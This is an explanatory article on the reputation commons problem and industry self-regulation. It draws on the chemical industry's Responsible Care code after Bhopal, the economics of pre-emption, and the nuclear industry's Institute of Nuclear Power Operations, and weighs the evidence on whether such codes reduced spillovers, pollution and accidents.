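# The reputation commons problem and why firms adopt collective self-regulation

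## How one firm's accident becomes every firm's problem

The reputation commons problem is a collective action problem among competing firms. When outsiders cannot tell a careful firm from a careless one, an accident at any firm damages the whole industry's reputation, and no firm can protect its own reputation through its conduct alone. The management scholars Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett set out the problem in "Strategic Responses to the Reputation Commons Problem", a chapter of Hoffman and Ventresca's *Organizations, Policy, and the Natural Environment* (2002). Their account is one of two standard explanations of industry self-regulation, in which competitors jointly write rules that go beyond the law and voluntarily follow them. The other is pre-emption, in which firms regulate themselves to avoid stricter government regulation.

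Managers described the problem before it had a name. Dave Buzelli, a vice president of Dow Chemical, recalled that the deadly 1984 gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, taught his industry that a company could have the best performance in the world, "but if another company had an accident ...". Rees published the remark in 1997, and *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) quotes it alongside similar ones from other industries. For instance, an executive of the oil company Amoco complained after the 1989 Exxon Valdez tanker spill that his firm had to live with "the sins of our brothers".

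### From fisheries to reputations

A commons is a resource that many parties share and that any one of them can damage for everyone. A fishery is the usual example. A fisherman who takes an extra tonne keeps the whole gain, but everyone who fishes there has a smaller stock to draw on next year. Each fisherman therefore has reason to take too much. Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that users acting this way will ruin any commons that nobody regulates.

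Mancur Olson had reached a similarly bleak view in 1965 by considering collective goods, which benefit every member of a group whether or not that member helped to provide them. If nobody can compel members to contribute, each does best by free riding, which means enjoying the good while leaving others to provide it. By Hardin's and Olson's reasoning, only a state or private ownership can rescue a commons, and voluntary codes of conduct should never get started.

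Elinor Ostrom replied with cases in which users of fisheries, forests and groundwater had written their own rules and largely kept them. They did so in places where they could negotiate, watch one another and punish violations. In some New England lobster grounds, lobstermen punish overfishing by cutting the buoys off the offender's traps.

Firms in a modern industry may share something intangible rather than a physical resource, but their incentives are similar to those in the fishery. As Barnett and King point out, American nuclear operators did not set up a joint safety body because they were running out of uranium, and brewers did not write an advertising code to conserve barley. A firm that skimps on safety keeps all of the saving while its rivals bear part of the expected damage, and a firm that spends on safety bears the full cost while its rivals get part of the benefit.

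### Judging together and punishing together

Barnett and King, restating in 2008 an argument they had made with Lenox, held that a reputation commons arises when observers cannot judge each firm independently of its rivals, so that one firm's actions change what they think of another. Yue and Ingram, in *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem*, give three reasons why this happens so often. First, firms in one industry have similar technology and management, so news about one is to some degree news about all. Second, outsiders usually lack the expertise to tell the firms apart, or would have to spend too much to acquire it. Third, people give extreme events too much weight when they form an impression of a group. After BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, one index of the energy industry's reputation fell by 25%.

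Outsiders can also punish all the firms in an industry for harm that only some of them caused. A regulator may know which factories pollute most and still write one rule for the whole industry, because a single rule is cheaper to administer and leaves officials less room for corruption. In other cases, regulators punish firms together mainly because they cannot tell which ones are responsible. The US government, for example, charged all chemical producers a fee to clean up the country's toxic waste dumps because it could not establish which firms had filled them. A careful firm may improve its reputation by proving its good record, but this will not exempt it from a rule that covers everyone.

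Campaigners also create a shared risk by picking targets more or less arbitrarily. Nike and Starbucks faced protests over working conditions, although, according to Barnett and King, the two companies' suppliers treated workers no worse than their rivals' suppliers did, and sometimes better. Yue and Ingram add that high standards can even attract campaigners, who expect a responsible firm to give in sooner.

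The firms also don't decide who belongs to the group. In a 1991 speech reproduced in Webb's *Voluntary Codes*, Jean Bélanger, president of the Canadian chemical producers' association, warned that a mistake by a paint or plating company would produce headlines about mishandled chemicals, and that "we will all be tarred by the same brush". Those companies might have had no part in any code that Bélanger's members wrote.

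Share prices give some evidence of spillover, meaning harm to firms that were not at fault. Barnett and King cite a 1985 study by Jarrell and Peltzman, which found that a recall by one drug company lowered the value of a portfolio of 50 rivals by 1%. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company that had built the faulty ones, even though some disappointed customers would presumably have switched to General Motors. These studies measure the harm but do not isolate its cause. Investors may have feared new rules, weaker demand for cars in general, or the same defect in the rival's product.

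### Why outsiders rely on the group's record

The economic theory behind this comes from Jean Tirole's *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996). It starts from the fact that outsiders see an individual's track record imperfectly, so they use the group's record to fill the gap. The theory requires that outsiders see some, but not all, of each member's conduct. If they saw all of it, they would have no use for the group's record, and if they saw none of it, members would gain nothing by behaving well and would have no reason to keep up the group's good name.

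In the 1993 working paper version of Tirole's model, a buyer meets a supplier and offers either a valuable job or a lesser one, on which cheating does less damage. Some suppliers never cheat, some always do, and the rest cheat when they would gain from it. The buyer may discover that a supplier has cheated before, but a clean record might only mean that nothing came to light, so the buyer also considers how common cheating is in the group. Two outcomes can then sustain themselves. If the group is mostly honest, buyers trust a clean record, which gives suppliers a reason to keep one. If it is mostly dishonest, buyers distrust everybody, so suppliers gain little from honesty and enough of them cheat to justify the distrust.

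One bad period can move a group permanently from honesty to dishonesty. Those who cheated have already spoiled their records, so they have less to lose by cheating again. Buyers cannot tell newcomers from old offenders and distrust both, so newcomers find honesty unrewarding and start to cheat too. Tirole attributes this to the "original sin" of their elders. In the 1993 model, a brief crackdown does not restore trust, which returns only after a long enough run of good behaviour.

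Tirole had in mind groups such as a country's officials or a company's workers. Management scholars applied the idea to the firms in an industry, but an industry lacks the discipline an employer can impose. A car buyer does not know who assembled the car, but the manufacturer does, and workers take care because the manufacturer can dismiss them. Competitors cannot dismiss one another, and Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, observes that antitrust law also stops them from jointly boycotting a rival or raising its costs, and that a firm can escape the penalties in a voluntary code by leaving it.

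A common name can also have benefits. Neeman, Öry and Yu (2019), in *The benefit of collective reputation*, modelled two firms that sell either under one brand or under separate ones. The common brand tempts each firm to free ride on the other's investment in quality in the long run, but in the short run it makes each firm less tempted to exploit a good reputation by cutting quality while customers still expect the old standard.

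How far an industry has a commons problem depends on its stakeholders: the regulators, customers, investors, insurers, neighbours and campaigners who can reward or punish a firm. Lenox sorts them by whether they can assess a firm's performance and whether they can compare it with its competitors. Stakeholders who can do both will punish the worst firms and reward the best, which gives each firm a reason to improve without a joint code. Stakeholders who can do neither punish firms arbitrarily, often choosing the largest. Those who can rank firms but have only a crude idea of how any of them performs at least direct their penalties at particular firms. Even if a careful firm publishes detailed data, outsiders can assess it but not compare it with competitors that publish nothing. Lenox expects them to be indifferent at best, and at worst to attack the firm that made itself easy to scrutinise.

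A government could make firms less dependent on a shared reputation by making them easier to compare. Lenox gives the example of the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database of toxic emissions from individual American factories. Without such data, firms have to consider acting together.

### Five firms and a safety programme

A hypothetical industry of five identical firms shows what acting together involves. Each firm has a 20% chance of an accident in any year. An accident costs that firm $100m and each of its four rivals $40m in lost sales, higher premiums and compliance with new rules, so the industry loses $260m in total. A safety programme costs a firm $15m a year and cuts its chance of an accident from 20% to 10%.

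A firm deciding alone counts only its own loss. Cutting the chance of a $100m loss by ten percentage points saves it an expected $10m a year, less than the programme's $15m price, so it does not buy the programme. The same cut saves the industry $26m, because an accident costs all the firms together $260m. If all five firms adopt the programme, the expected yearly cost to each, counting accidents and the programme, falls from $52m to $41m.

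Even after agreeing to take part, each firm would do better if the other four paid and it did not. A lone defector's expected cost is $36m. The four that keep paying bear $45m each, which is more than before the defection but less than the $52m they would face with no programme. With only three participants, each bears $49m, which is still less than $52m. If those three believe that the programme would collapse if any of them left, each has reason to stay, even though two rivals benefit without paying. Lenox draws on a similar result by Segerson and Dawson to explain why codes can survive free riding when Olson's argument implies that they should collapse.

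Real firms also differ, and Lenox classes them by whether they join the collective programme and whether they improve their conduct. Leaders do both. They tend to be large firms with most of their business in the industry, which may be because they bear more of the loss from an accident. In the example, if a single company owned three of the five plants, an accident at one would cost it $180m in total, and the safety programme would pay for itself at each plant without any agreement. Loners improve without joining. A firm in the example would do so if its own accident would cost it more than $150m, perhaps because its brand is unusually exposed. Free riders neither join nor improve.

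Laggards, which join a code without improving, may damage it more than free riders do. They save the $15m and still get the benefit of being members. A code with no inspections or expulsions will attract such firms, and outsiders will then learn little from a firm's membership. Lenox proposes checking members and expelling those that fail. If a code were strict enough to keep laggards out, outsiders could tell members from non-members, and the leaders could keep the benefit of their spending to themselves, which Lenox calls privatising the reputation commons.

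### Safety or reassurance

Firms can protect their industry's reputation by having fewer accidents. But a reputation, as Yue and Ingram stress, is a set of perceptions, and firms can also change perceptions without changing what they do. In this way a reputation differs from a fishery, where stocks recover only if people catch fewer fish.

Barnett and King describe several ways a joint programme could lower the risk of collective sanctions even if average performance stayed the same. Firms could lobby together, pool their advertising, agree on a consistent message, or inform the public about hazards before an accident happens. They cite Slovic and Weber's observation that a train wreck with many deaths may cause little public disturbance, since people think they understand trains, whereas a small incident at a nuclear waste repository can cause a great deal. Information that makes a plant's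 hazards more familiar therefore reduces how much the next accident seems to reveal about every other plant. Such information can be honest, and it helps outsiders who mistakenly panic about a safe firm because of an unsafe one. But reassurance has the same effect on incentives whether or not it is deserved.

Suppose the five firms can buy a publicity programme for $5m each, and that it cuts the harm to each rival from $40m to $10m. An accident now costs the industry $140m instead of $260m. The safety programme still lowers the chance of an accident by ten percentage points, but that reduction is now worth only $14m. Because the safety programme still costs $15m, the firms drop it and buy the publicity programme.

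| What all five firms buy | Expected yearly cost per firm | Expected accidents a year in the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $52m | 1 |
| Safety only | $41m | 0.5 |
| Publicity only | $33m | 1 |
| Safety and publicity | $34m | 0.5 |

Publicity alone is the cheapest choice by $1m a firm, but it leaves accidents as frequent as when the firms did nothing. This result depends on outsiders continuing to believe the publicity despite an accident every year or so, and they might well stop. Once the harm to each rival rose back above $12.5m, the safety programme would again be worth its price to the industry. A shared reputation can therefore push firms either to improve safety or to reassure outsiders, depending on the relative costs and on how hard outsiders are to persuade.

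The table does not include harm to the people injured in the accidents. Suppose each accident also did $200m of harm to neighbours who could not get compensation. Each firm that adopted the safety programme would spare them an expected $20m of harm a year, which is more than the programme costs, but the firms would still choose publicity alone. Harm to the public affects their choice only through the penalties it brings, such as court-awarded damages, lost customers or new laws.

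## The chemical industry after Bhopal

On 3 December 1984, methyl isocyanate leaked from Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal and killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people, by the estimate Barnett and King use. The leak is the deadliest industrial accident on record. Union Carbide's chairman, Warren Anderson, soon told the trade press: "This is not a Carbide issue. This is an industry issue."

Anderson had an obvious interest in saying so, but insurers behaved as if he were right. One broker remarked in early 1985 that Bhopal had given underwriters "an excuse to say no", and they became wary even of chemical operations that posed no hazard to the public. A Monsanto executive also complained that newspapers now put minor spills on the front page.

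Industry polls show that the share of the public with a favourable view of chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, while the unfavourable share rose from 40% to 58%. The polls span the whole decade, so they do not show how much of the decline Bhopal caused. They also show that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, except those who lived within a few miles of a plant.

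### What Responsible Care required

The industry's main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded with a code named Responsible Care, which its members ratified in October 1989. The association's roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output, and each had to adopt the code to remain a member. The code's stated purpose was to improve safety and environmental performance and thereby the industry's image. Lenox notes that the association also hoped to avoid costly government intervention, so Responsible Care fits both standard explanations of self-regulation.

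The first element, Community Awareness and Emergency Response, required companies to tell neighbours about the risks of their plants and respond to their concerns. Companies gave thousands of plant tours, and the association spent millions on advertising. Other elements covered pollution, process safety, workers' health, distribution, and the handling of products by suppliers and customers. In all, the code listed more than 100 management practices.

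Responsible Care, the Chemical Manufacturers Association's program, set no targets for results. Its pollution element, for example, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a firm could comply by redesigning its production process or by using less paper in its offices. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive, which no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled any firm for falling short.

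### Share prices before and after the code

Barnett and King used share prices to test whether the code reduced spillovers. They followed 735 firms with chemical operations from 1980 to 2000 and searched newspapers for accidents. From 359 candidates, they discarded cases such as chlorine burns in swimming pools and overturned tanker trucks, along with accidents that injured nobody, accidents that coincided with other company news, and accidents whose basic facts they could not establish. They also excluded Bhopal because it was so extreme. That left 92 accidents.

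For each accident, they used about a year of earlier trading to estimate how each firm's shares normally moved with the stock market. From this they calculated each firm's expected return over the next five days and counted any shortfall as harm from the accident. The firms that had the accidents fell short by an average of 1.0%.

Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other firms in the same line of business about 0.3% of their value. That loss rose to about 1.1% between Bhopal and the end of 1989, then fell to almost nothing from 1990, when the code was in force. So in the late 1980s a firm could expect to lose about as much from a rival's accident as firms lost on average from their own accidents over the two decades.

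Barnett and King found no sign that investors treated membership as a mark of quality. When another firm had an accident, members' shares did no better than non-members'. But before the code, an accident at a member firm lowered other firms' share prices by about 0.8 percentage points more than an accident at a non-member did. After the code, this gap closed and slightly reversed. The code apparently limited the damage that members' accidents did to other firms, and non-members gained as much from this as members did.

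It is therefore puzzling that firms joined, because each participant paid for a benefit that went largely to its rivals, as in the hypothetical five-firm industry. Barnett and King leave the question open, though they mention reports that large chemical companies pressed their suppliers to take part. *Tarred and Untarred by the Same Brush* (Barnett 2007) offers evidence of a private benefit. Chemical firms' share prices became more volatile after Bhopal, and this volatility later fell for members of Responsible Care but not for non-members. This finding is compatible with Barnett and King's, because volatility reflects all the news about a firm, not only accidents at its rivals. But members also differed from non-members in size and line of business, which may explain why their volatility fell.

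### How strong is the share-price evidence?

The study covers only one industry, so it has no comparison for what would have happened without a code, and much else changed in the same years. The Toxics Release Inventory, the public database of factory emissions, began in 1987 and might have reduced spillovers by itself. In 1992, the federal workplace safety agency issued a new rule on hazardous chemical processes. Memories of Bhopal also faded, although Barnett and King found that the time since the disaster did not explain the pattern.

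Their best answer to these rival explanations comes from comparing accidents at members with accidents at non-members. Fading memories should have reduced the harm from both, but the harm fell mainly for accidents at members. The pattern also held when they compared only accidents in the same year.

The true uncertainty in Barnett and King's results is probably larger than their published figures. The analysis has 30,751 observations, but each is one firm's return after one accident, so there are about 330 for every accident. Those returns cover the same five days. If the price of oil jumped that week, many of the firms' shares would have moved together for reasons unrelated to the accident. Barnett and King removed the movements of the stock market as a whole, but not those specific to chemical companies. The only correction to their standard errors that they report, White's method, allows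 for some observations being noisier than others but not for firms moving together.

If *n* firms share each accident and the unexplained parts of their returns have a correlation of ρ, a standard formula implies that the ordinary standard error of a comparison between accidents is too small by a factor of √(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ). With 330 firms and a correlation of 0.02, the factor is about 2.8. The 0.02 is an assumption, chosen to show that even a weak correlation can have a large effect. Researchers usually treat an estimate as statistically significant when it is at least twice its standard error. The table applies the correction to the three main findings.

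| Finding | Estimate, in percentage points | Estimate ÷ standard error, as published | Same ratio with a correlation of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spillovers grew after Bhopal | 0.75 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| Spillovers shrank after the code | 1.02 | 6.8 | 2.5 |
| Under the code, members' accidents did less harm to others | 1.08 | 3.1 | 1.1 |

Only the drop in spillovers after 1989 would remain significant. The evidence for a rise after Bhopal is especially weak, because just 4% of the observations predate the disaster, or about four accidents if each contributed a similar number of firms.

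Barnett and King suggest that the code worked by making plants' hazards familiar before an accident happened. They quote a city manager who lost many of his fears after touring an Exxon plant. But they did not measure how much any firm communicated, and other evidence casts doubt on how open members were. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, report that a campaign group telephoned 192 members' facilities in 1992 with nine questions about their policies. Only 58% responded, and 17% of those answered every question. When the group repeated the exercise in 1998, a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to share the information the code required.

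The timing also fits poorly with the idea that the community outreach programme reassured investors. Li and colleagues date its launch to 1985, four years before the full code, so some of the benefit should have appeared in the late 1980s, when Barnett and King found the largest spillovers. The programme may have needed several years to take effect, but the share prices cannot show whether it did.

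### Who joined, and whether they polluted less

King and Lenox had earlier examined whether members reduced their pollution. They described two ways a code without penalties might fail. The first is adverse selection. If the association cannot keep poor performers out, they have the most reason to join, because membership makes them look like everyone else. The second is moral hazard. A firm may make less effort after joining, because membership relieves the pressure from outsiders and nobody checks its work.

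Other scholars expected the code to work even without penalties. The association held thousands of meetings at which executives could embarrass a lagging firm or learn from a better one, and members might gradually come to share higher standards. If so, members should have improved faster than non-members, whereas moral hazard implies slower improvement.

King and Lenox compared members with non-members using emissions reports from 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted emissions by toxicity and judged each facility against others of its size in the same line of business. Firms that joined tended to be dirtier than their peers and to operate in dirtier parts of the industry. This is consistent with adverse selection, but it does not prove that firms joined to hide poor performance, because dirty firms also had more to learn from the programme.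 Large, well-known firms that specialised in chemicals were also more likely to join, and they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation.

After joining, members cut their emissions no faster than non-members. In the simpler version of the analysis, they improved more slowly, and the difference was statistically significant. It was no longer significant when King and Lenox controlled for all of each firm's fixed characteristics, but that version is a weak test of the code's effect because it relies only on the few firms that joined or left during the period.

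The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. A member could therefore truthfully report large reductions that the code had not caused. After 1989, non-members' annual rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about two. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have drawn attention to the firms outside it. Members may also have made the easiest cuts already, or have reported their emissions more carefully from the start and so looked dirtier than they were.

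A deeper problem with the comparison is that firms chose whether to join. If those that joined were the ones that found pollution hardest to reduce, they would have lagged behind with or without the code. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to address this with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for influences on a company's decision to join that had no direct bearing on the plant they were studying. Suppose Dow faces local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining the code then costs Dow less, since it has to make some of the improvements anyway, and all its plants become members. But the pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to change a plant in Louisiana, so if the Louisiana plant's emissions change, the code is the likely cause.

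By this method, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with what it would otherwise have been. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the estimated increase equals roughly four years of that decline. The exact figure is uncertain, because an earlier working paper by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found no clear average effect on pollution per employee, and increases of 7–9% in some versions of the analysis. The estimate would also be biased if Dow applied what it had learned in New Jersey to its other plants, but that would have made those plants cleaner and made the code look more effective than it was. None of these analyses found that membership made plants cleaner on average.

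### The accident evidence

The same researchers found a more favourable result for accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital.

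In a presentation of the research, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran report a higher raw accident rate at member plants (1.59 a year per 100 plants) than at non-member plants (1.12). Their conclusion that the code helped therefore depends on how many accidents member plants would have had without it. They use a model to estimate that rate at 4.31 per 100 plants, nearly four times the rate at non-members.

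Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used a federal rule on hazardous air pollutants to separate the effect of the code from differences between the firms that joined it and those that did not. Firms that emitted a lot of these pollutants had to cut them anyway, so joining the code cost them little extra. They argue that the rule had no direct effect on accidents, because a device that burns off fumes before they leave the plant does not stop a tank from exploding. But if firms made their plants safer while refitting them to meet the rule, the method would wrongly attribute that improvement to the code.

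A simpler method, which compares member plants with non-member plants that have similar recorded characteristics, gives a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or roughly 30%. This method cannot account for differences that the data do not record. The larger estimate is significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%, and the estimate for fatal accidents alone is too uncertain to show any effect.

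A plausible reason a code might reduce accidents but not pollution is that preventing accidents saves a firm money on insurance and legal claims, and often requires managers' attention more than new equipment. Responsible Care made chief executives sign safety reports and answer to their counterparts at regional meetings. Cutting emissions, by contrast, can mean rebuilding a production line, and a firm gains little from it when the law does not limit the pollutant.

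Later data weaken the case that the code made plants safer. Li and colleagues applied a similar model to the years 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents among members. The code may have reduced accidents only in the early years, with non-members later catching up. The law did move towards the code. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) cites an estimate that laws and regulations covered 13% of the code's original activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002. Alternatively, the earlier result may have been an artefact of the method or the period.

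### Adding outside auditors

Outside inspection should have helped if the code's main weakness was that nobody checked its members. *Policing Pollution* (Gunningham, 1994), an assessment for Australia's Criminology Research Council, had already listed collective action problems among the programme's weaknesses. The American association introduced voluntary reviews by other member companies in 1996, but the reviewers did not look for breaches of the law or measure emissions. In 2002 the association announced that independent auditors would have to certify every member. Certification became mandatory in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete the first round.

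Two studies compared how members and non-members changed once the certification requirement took effect. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) examined 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same period. Serious accidents are rare, so a modest improvement could have gone undetected.

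The scope of the audits helps to explain these results. Auditors certified that a company had a system for setting environmental and safety goals and tracking its progress, but the standard did not specify how clean or safe a plant had to be. Such an audit can catch a firm that ignores the code altogether, but it is much less effective against a firm that keeps good records and sets itself easy goals.

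Nearly 1,200 facilities now undergo outside audits, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024). The association's press release *ACC Members Are Safer and Cleaner Than Ever Before* (2024) compares its members' worker safety with that of American manufacturing as a whole. A comparison with chemical plants outside Responsible Care would reveal more about the code.

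### Did investors have reason to be calmer?

Barnett and King argue that scholars were too quick to call self-regulation programmes failures for not improving members' performance, since the programmes' real function may be to reduce the risk of collective sanctions. If so, Responsible Care could have succeeded for chemical companies without helping the people who lived near their plants.

The emissions studies fit this account, since investors seem to have grown calmer about accidents while members' plants became no cleaner than other firms'. But investors were reacting to accidents, not routine emissions. If the code made members' plants safer in its early years, an accident at one plant was weaker evidence of danger at the others, and investors were right to react less. Otherwise, their calm owed more to publicity or to something other than the code. The accident studies are too uncertain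 to show which explanation is right. The chemical industry's experience also cannot show what a credible threat of punishment would have added, because members did not face one in the code's first decade.

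## Heading off the regulator: nuclear power and New York's banks

A government may punish an industry that does not punish its own members. Pre-emption, the other standard explanation of self-regulation, is based on this threat and does not depend on a shared reputation.

### Doing just enough to stop a law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, present a model in which citizens must inform themselves, organise and lobby to get a law passed, and will do so only if the law is worth more to them than the effort. Firms can therefore improve their conduct until the remaining gain from a law no longer justifies campaigning for it. Economists had long studied how an established company keeps rivals out of its market by making entry unprofitable, and this model applies similar reasoning to firms that deter citizens from political action by making them better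 off in advance.

Suppose a law would be worth $50m to the public, cost $20m to campaign for, and cost each of ten firms $8m. If the firms adopt a voluntary programme worth $30m to the public, the law would add only $20m. That is no more than the campaign would cost, so the public has no motive to campaign. If the programme costs the industry $30m in total, the firms spend $30m instead of $80m.

The public gets a weaker rule than the law, worth $30m instead of $50m, but saves the $20m cost of campaigning. It ends up $30m better off either way, so the firms keep the entire benefit of avoiding the law.

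How much the firms must offer depends on how easily their critics can organise. The programme would have to be worth $45m to the public if campaigning cost $5m, but only $5m if campaigning cost $45m. Pre-emption therefore tends to produce weak codes where the people at risk are scattered or poorly informed.

### Who pays for the programme

The firms still have to divide the $30m, and each is tempted to free ride, as in the five-firm industry. In *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, Dawson and Segerson (2003) work out how many firms will pay anyway. Their reasoning gives the following results for the ten firms.

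| Firms taking part | Cost to each | What happens if one leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $10m | The programme never starts, because the law would cost each firm only $8m |
| 4 | $7.5m | The other three give up, and the leaver pays $8m under the law |
| 5 | $6m | The other four carry on, and the leaver pays nothing |
| 10 | $3m | The other nine carry on, and the leaver pays nothing |

Only a group of four is stable. Each member knows that leaving would trigger the law, so each pays $7.5m while six rivals free ride. In a group of five or more, any one member can leave without triggering the law.

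The theory does not predict which four firms will pay. Any of the 210 possible groups of four would do, and every firm would rather be outside the group. The programme might also never start, since no firm would pay $30m alone to avoid a law that would cost it $8m. A trade association can help by getting several firms to commit at once.

Free riding can also make the improvement more expensive. In Dawson and Segerson's simplest case, two identical firms each emit ten units of pollution and earn $100. Cutting emissions costs a firm the square of the number of units it cuts, so two units cost $4 and four units cost $16. The government wants a total cut of four units and threatens a tax of $4 on every unit emitted. Under the tax, each firm would spend $4 to cut two units and pay $32 in tax on the other eight, leaving it with $64. If one firm voluntarily makes the whole cut, it keeps $84 and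 its rival keeps $100. Both prefer this to the tax, but the industry has spent $16 on a reduction that would have cost $8 if the firms had split it equally.

These calculations assume that firms do what they promise. McEvoy and Stranlund (2007), in *Costly Enforcement of Voluntary Environmental Agreements with Industries*, point out that enforcing even a voluntary agreement costs money. If inspections added $3m to the ten-firm programme, four firms would have to pay $8.25m each and would prefer the law. A fifth firm would have to join, bringing the cost down to $6.6m each.

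### Does pre-emption happen in practice?

Maxwell and his co-authors tested their model on releases of toxic chemicals across US states. They measured the threat of regulation by membership in conservation groups, since citizens who are already organised can campaign more easily. States with higher membership had larger cuts in toxic releases, as the model predicts.

A reputation commons could produce the same pattern. Conservation groups can organise boycotts and embarrass companies in the local press, and a state where many people join them probably has more customers and employees who care about pollution. The test is good evidence that firms respond to organised citizens, but weaker evidence that they do so to prevent a law.

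*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* provides more direct evidence from experiments on American voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter environmental rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. In the ten-firm example, six firms stay out without weakening the programme. But if holdouts make voters suspicious, the four participants may have to recruit them or offer the public more.

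The regulation of coal ash, a toxic residue from power stations, shows how pre-emption can go wrong. In its 2011 report to the US president, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling recounts that electric utilities opposed government rules on the ash and followed a voluntary plan instead. The federal environmental regulator stepped back. In 2008 an earthen dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The public in the model knows what a voluntary programme is worth, but real people may learn that only after an accident.

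### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

On 28 March 1979, part of the reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission told the federal regulator to impose strict standards and the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, the industry looked to the nuclear navy's safety record for lessons, and the institute's first chief executive was a retired admiral.

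The utilities' motive was closer to protecting a reputation commons than to avoiding stricter regulation, which was coming anyway. The institute's founding chairman recalled realising that an accident at any American plant would affect all the others: "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994), the first in-depth account of the industry's transformation, takes its title from the remark. The utilities also feared being shut down together, which would have been far worse than a new rule. Neither voters nor the government would have let them keep running reactors if accidents had continued.

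The Deepwater Horizon commission studied the institute as a possible model for the oil industry and described its inspections. About 20 people inspected each site every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one inspection. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and up to two more writing and reviewing their report. They also watched operators respond to simulated emergencies.

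Each site received a grade from one, the best, to five. Every year the institute's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 nuclear utilities in a private room and revealed every site's grade. About 40% of sites received a one, and 10–15% received a three or four. An executive whose plant had a four had to immediately explain the grade to the others. A five meant the plant had to shut down, but the institute had not given a five since the late 1980s. At dinner, in front of a larger audience, the institute congratulated only the plants with a one.

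Grades also affected what utilities paid for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that covers damage to the plants themselves, could see the grades and charged sites with better grades less. It also required each utility to belong to the institute or show that it had equivalent oversight. No utility had ever tried the alternative, and the insurer's board would have quickly discussed ending the coverage of any utility that left the institute.

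Besides the insurer, the institute could turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors. The institute kept individual grades confidential, but it told the agency when it found serious problems at a plant. The two worked together on Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant where inspectors found employees asleep on the job. From December 1984 the institute reported pervasive problems to the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, and followed up with more inspections and letters. In 1987 the agency ordered the plant to shut down. When the company submitted a plan to restart it, a panel of industry experts convened by the institute condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

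The case established the institute's authority among utilities. But the plant's problems had gone unfixed for more than two years despite warnings from other companies, until a government agency with the power to close the plant intervened.

The system survives in a modified form. According to the institute's own account in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (May 2026), evaluations still happen about every two years, and each utility's chief executive still hears a grade from one to five. Since 2021, however, the institute has alternated full reviews, traditionally done by 18 to 25 experts, with visits by a basic team of four. It sends larger teams to plants with weaker performance.

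### How much credit does the institute deserve?

American reactors became much more reliable after 1979. Industry figures in Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Nuclear Plants Get High Marks* (1996) show that unplanned automatic shutdowns fell by almost 90% between 1980 and 1995. By 1995 the median plant could produce 82.6% of its maximum output. Fewer sudden shutdowns suggest better safety, because each shutdown strains equipment and raises the risk of a serious accident.

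The institute cannot take all the credit for this improvement, because the government also tightened its oversight in the same years. David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell found in *Learning by Accident* that the risk of an unplanned outage fell substantially after the safety efforts led by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission following Three Mile Island. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* gives more of the credit to protest movements, whose members learned enough engineering to identify faults in individual plants. Utilities also had a financial reason to improve, since a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down.

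Every American nuclear utility belonged to the institute, so researchers cannot compare members with similar non-members, as those studying Responsible Care could. They also cannot isolate the effect of the institute's inspections by comparing plants before and after 1979, because government inspections changed at the same time.

Changes in ownership are a less convincing rival explanation. Hausman (2011), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, notes that utilities had sold about half of the country's reactors to independent power producers over the previous 15 years, and that earlier research found output rose sharply at those plants. But shutdowns fell mostly before these sales. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, found that the sales had little effect on emergency shutdowns, and none they could reliably detect in data from before 2008.

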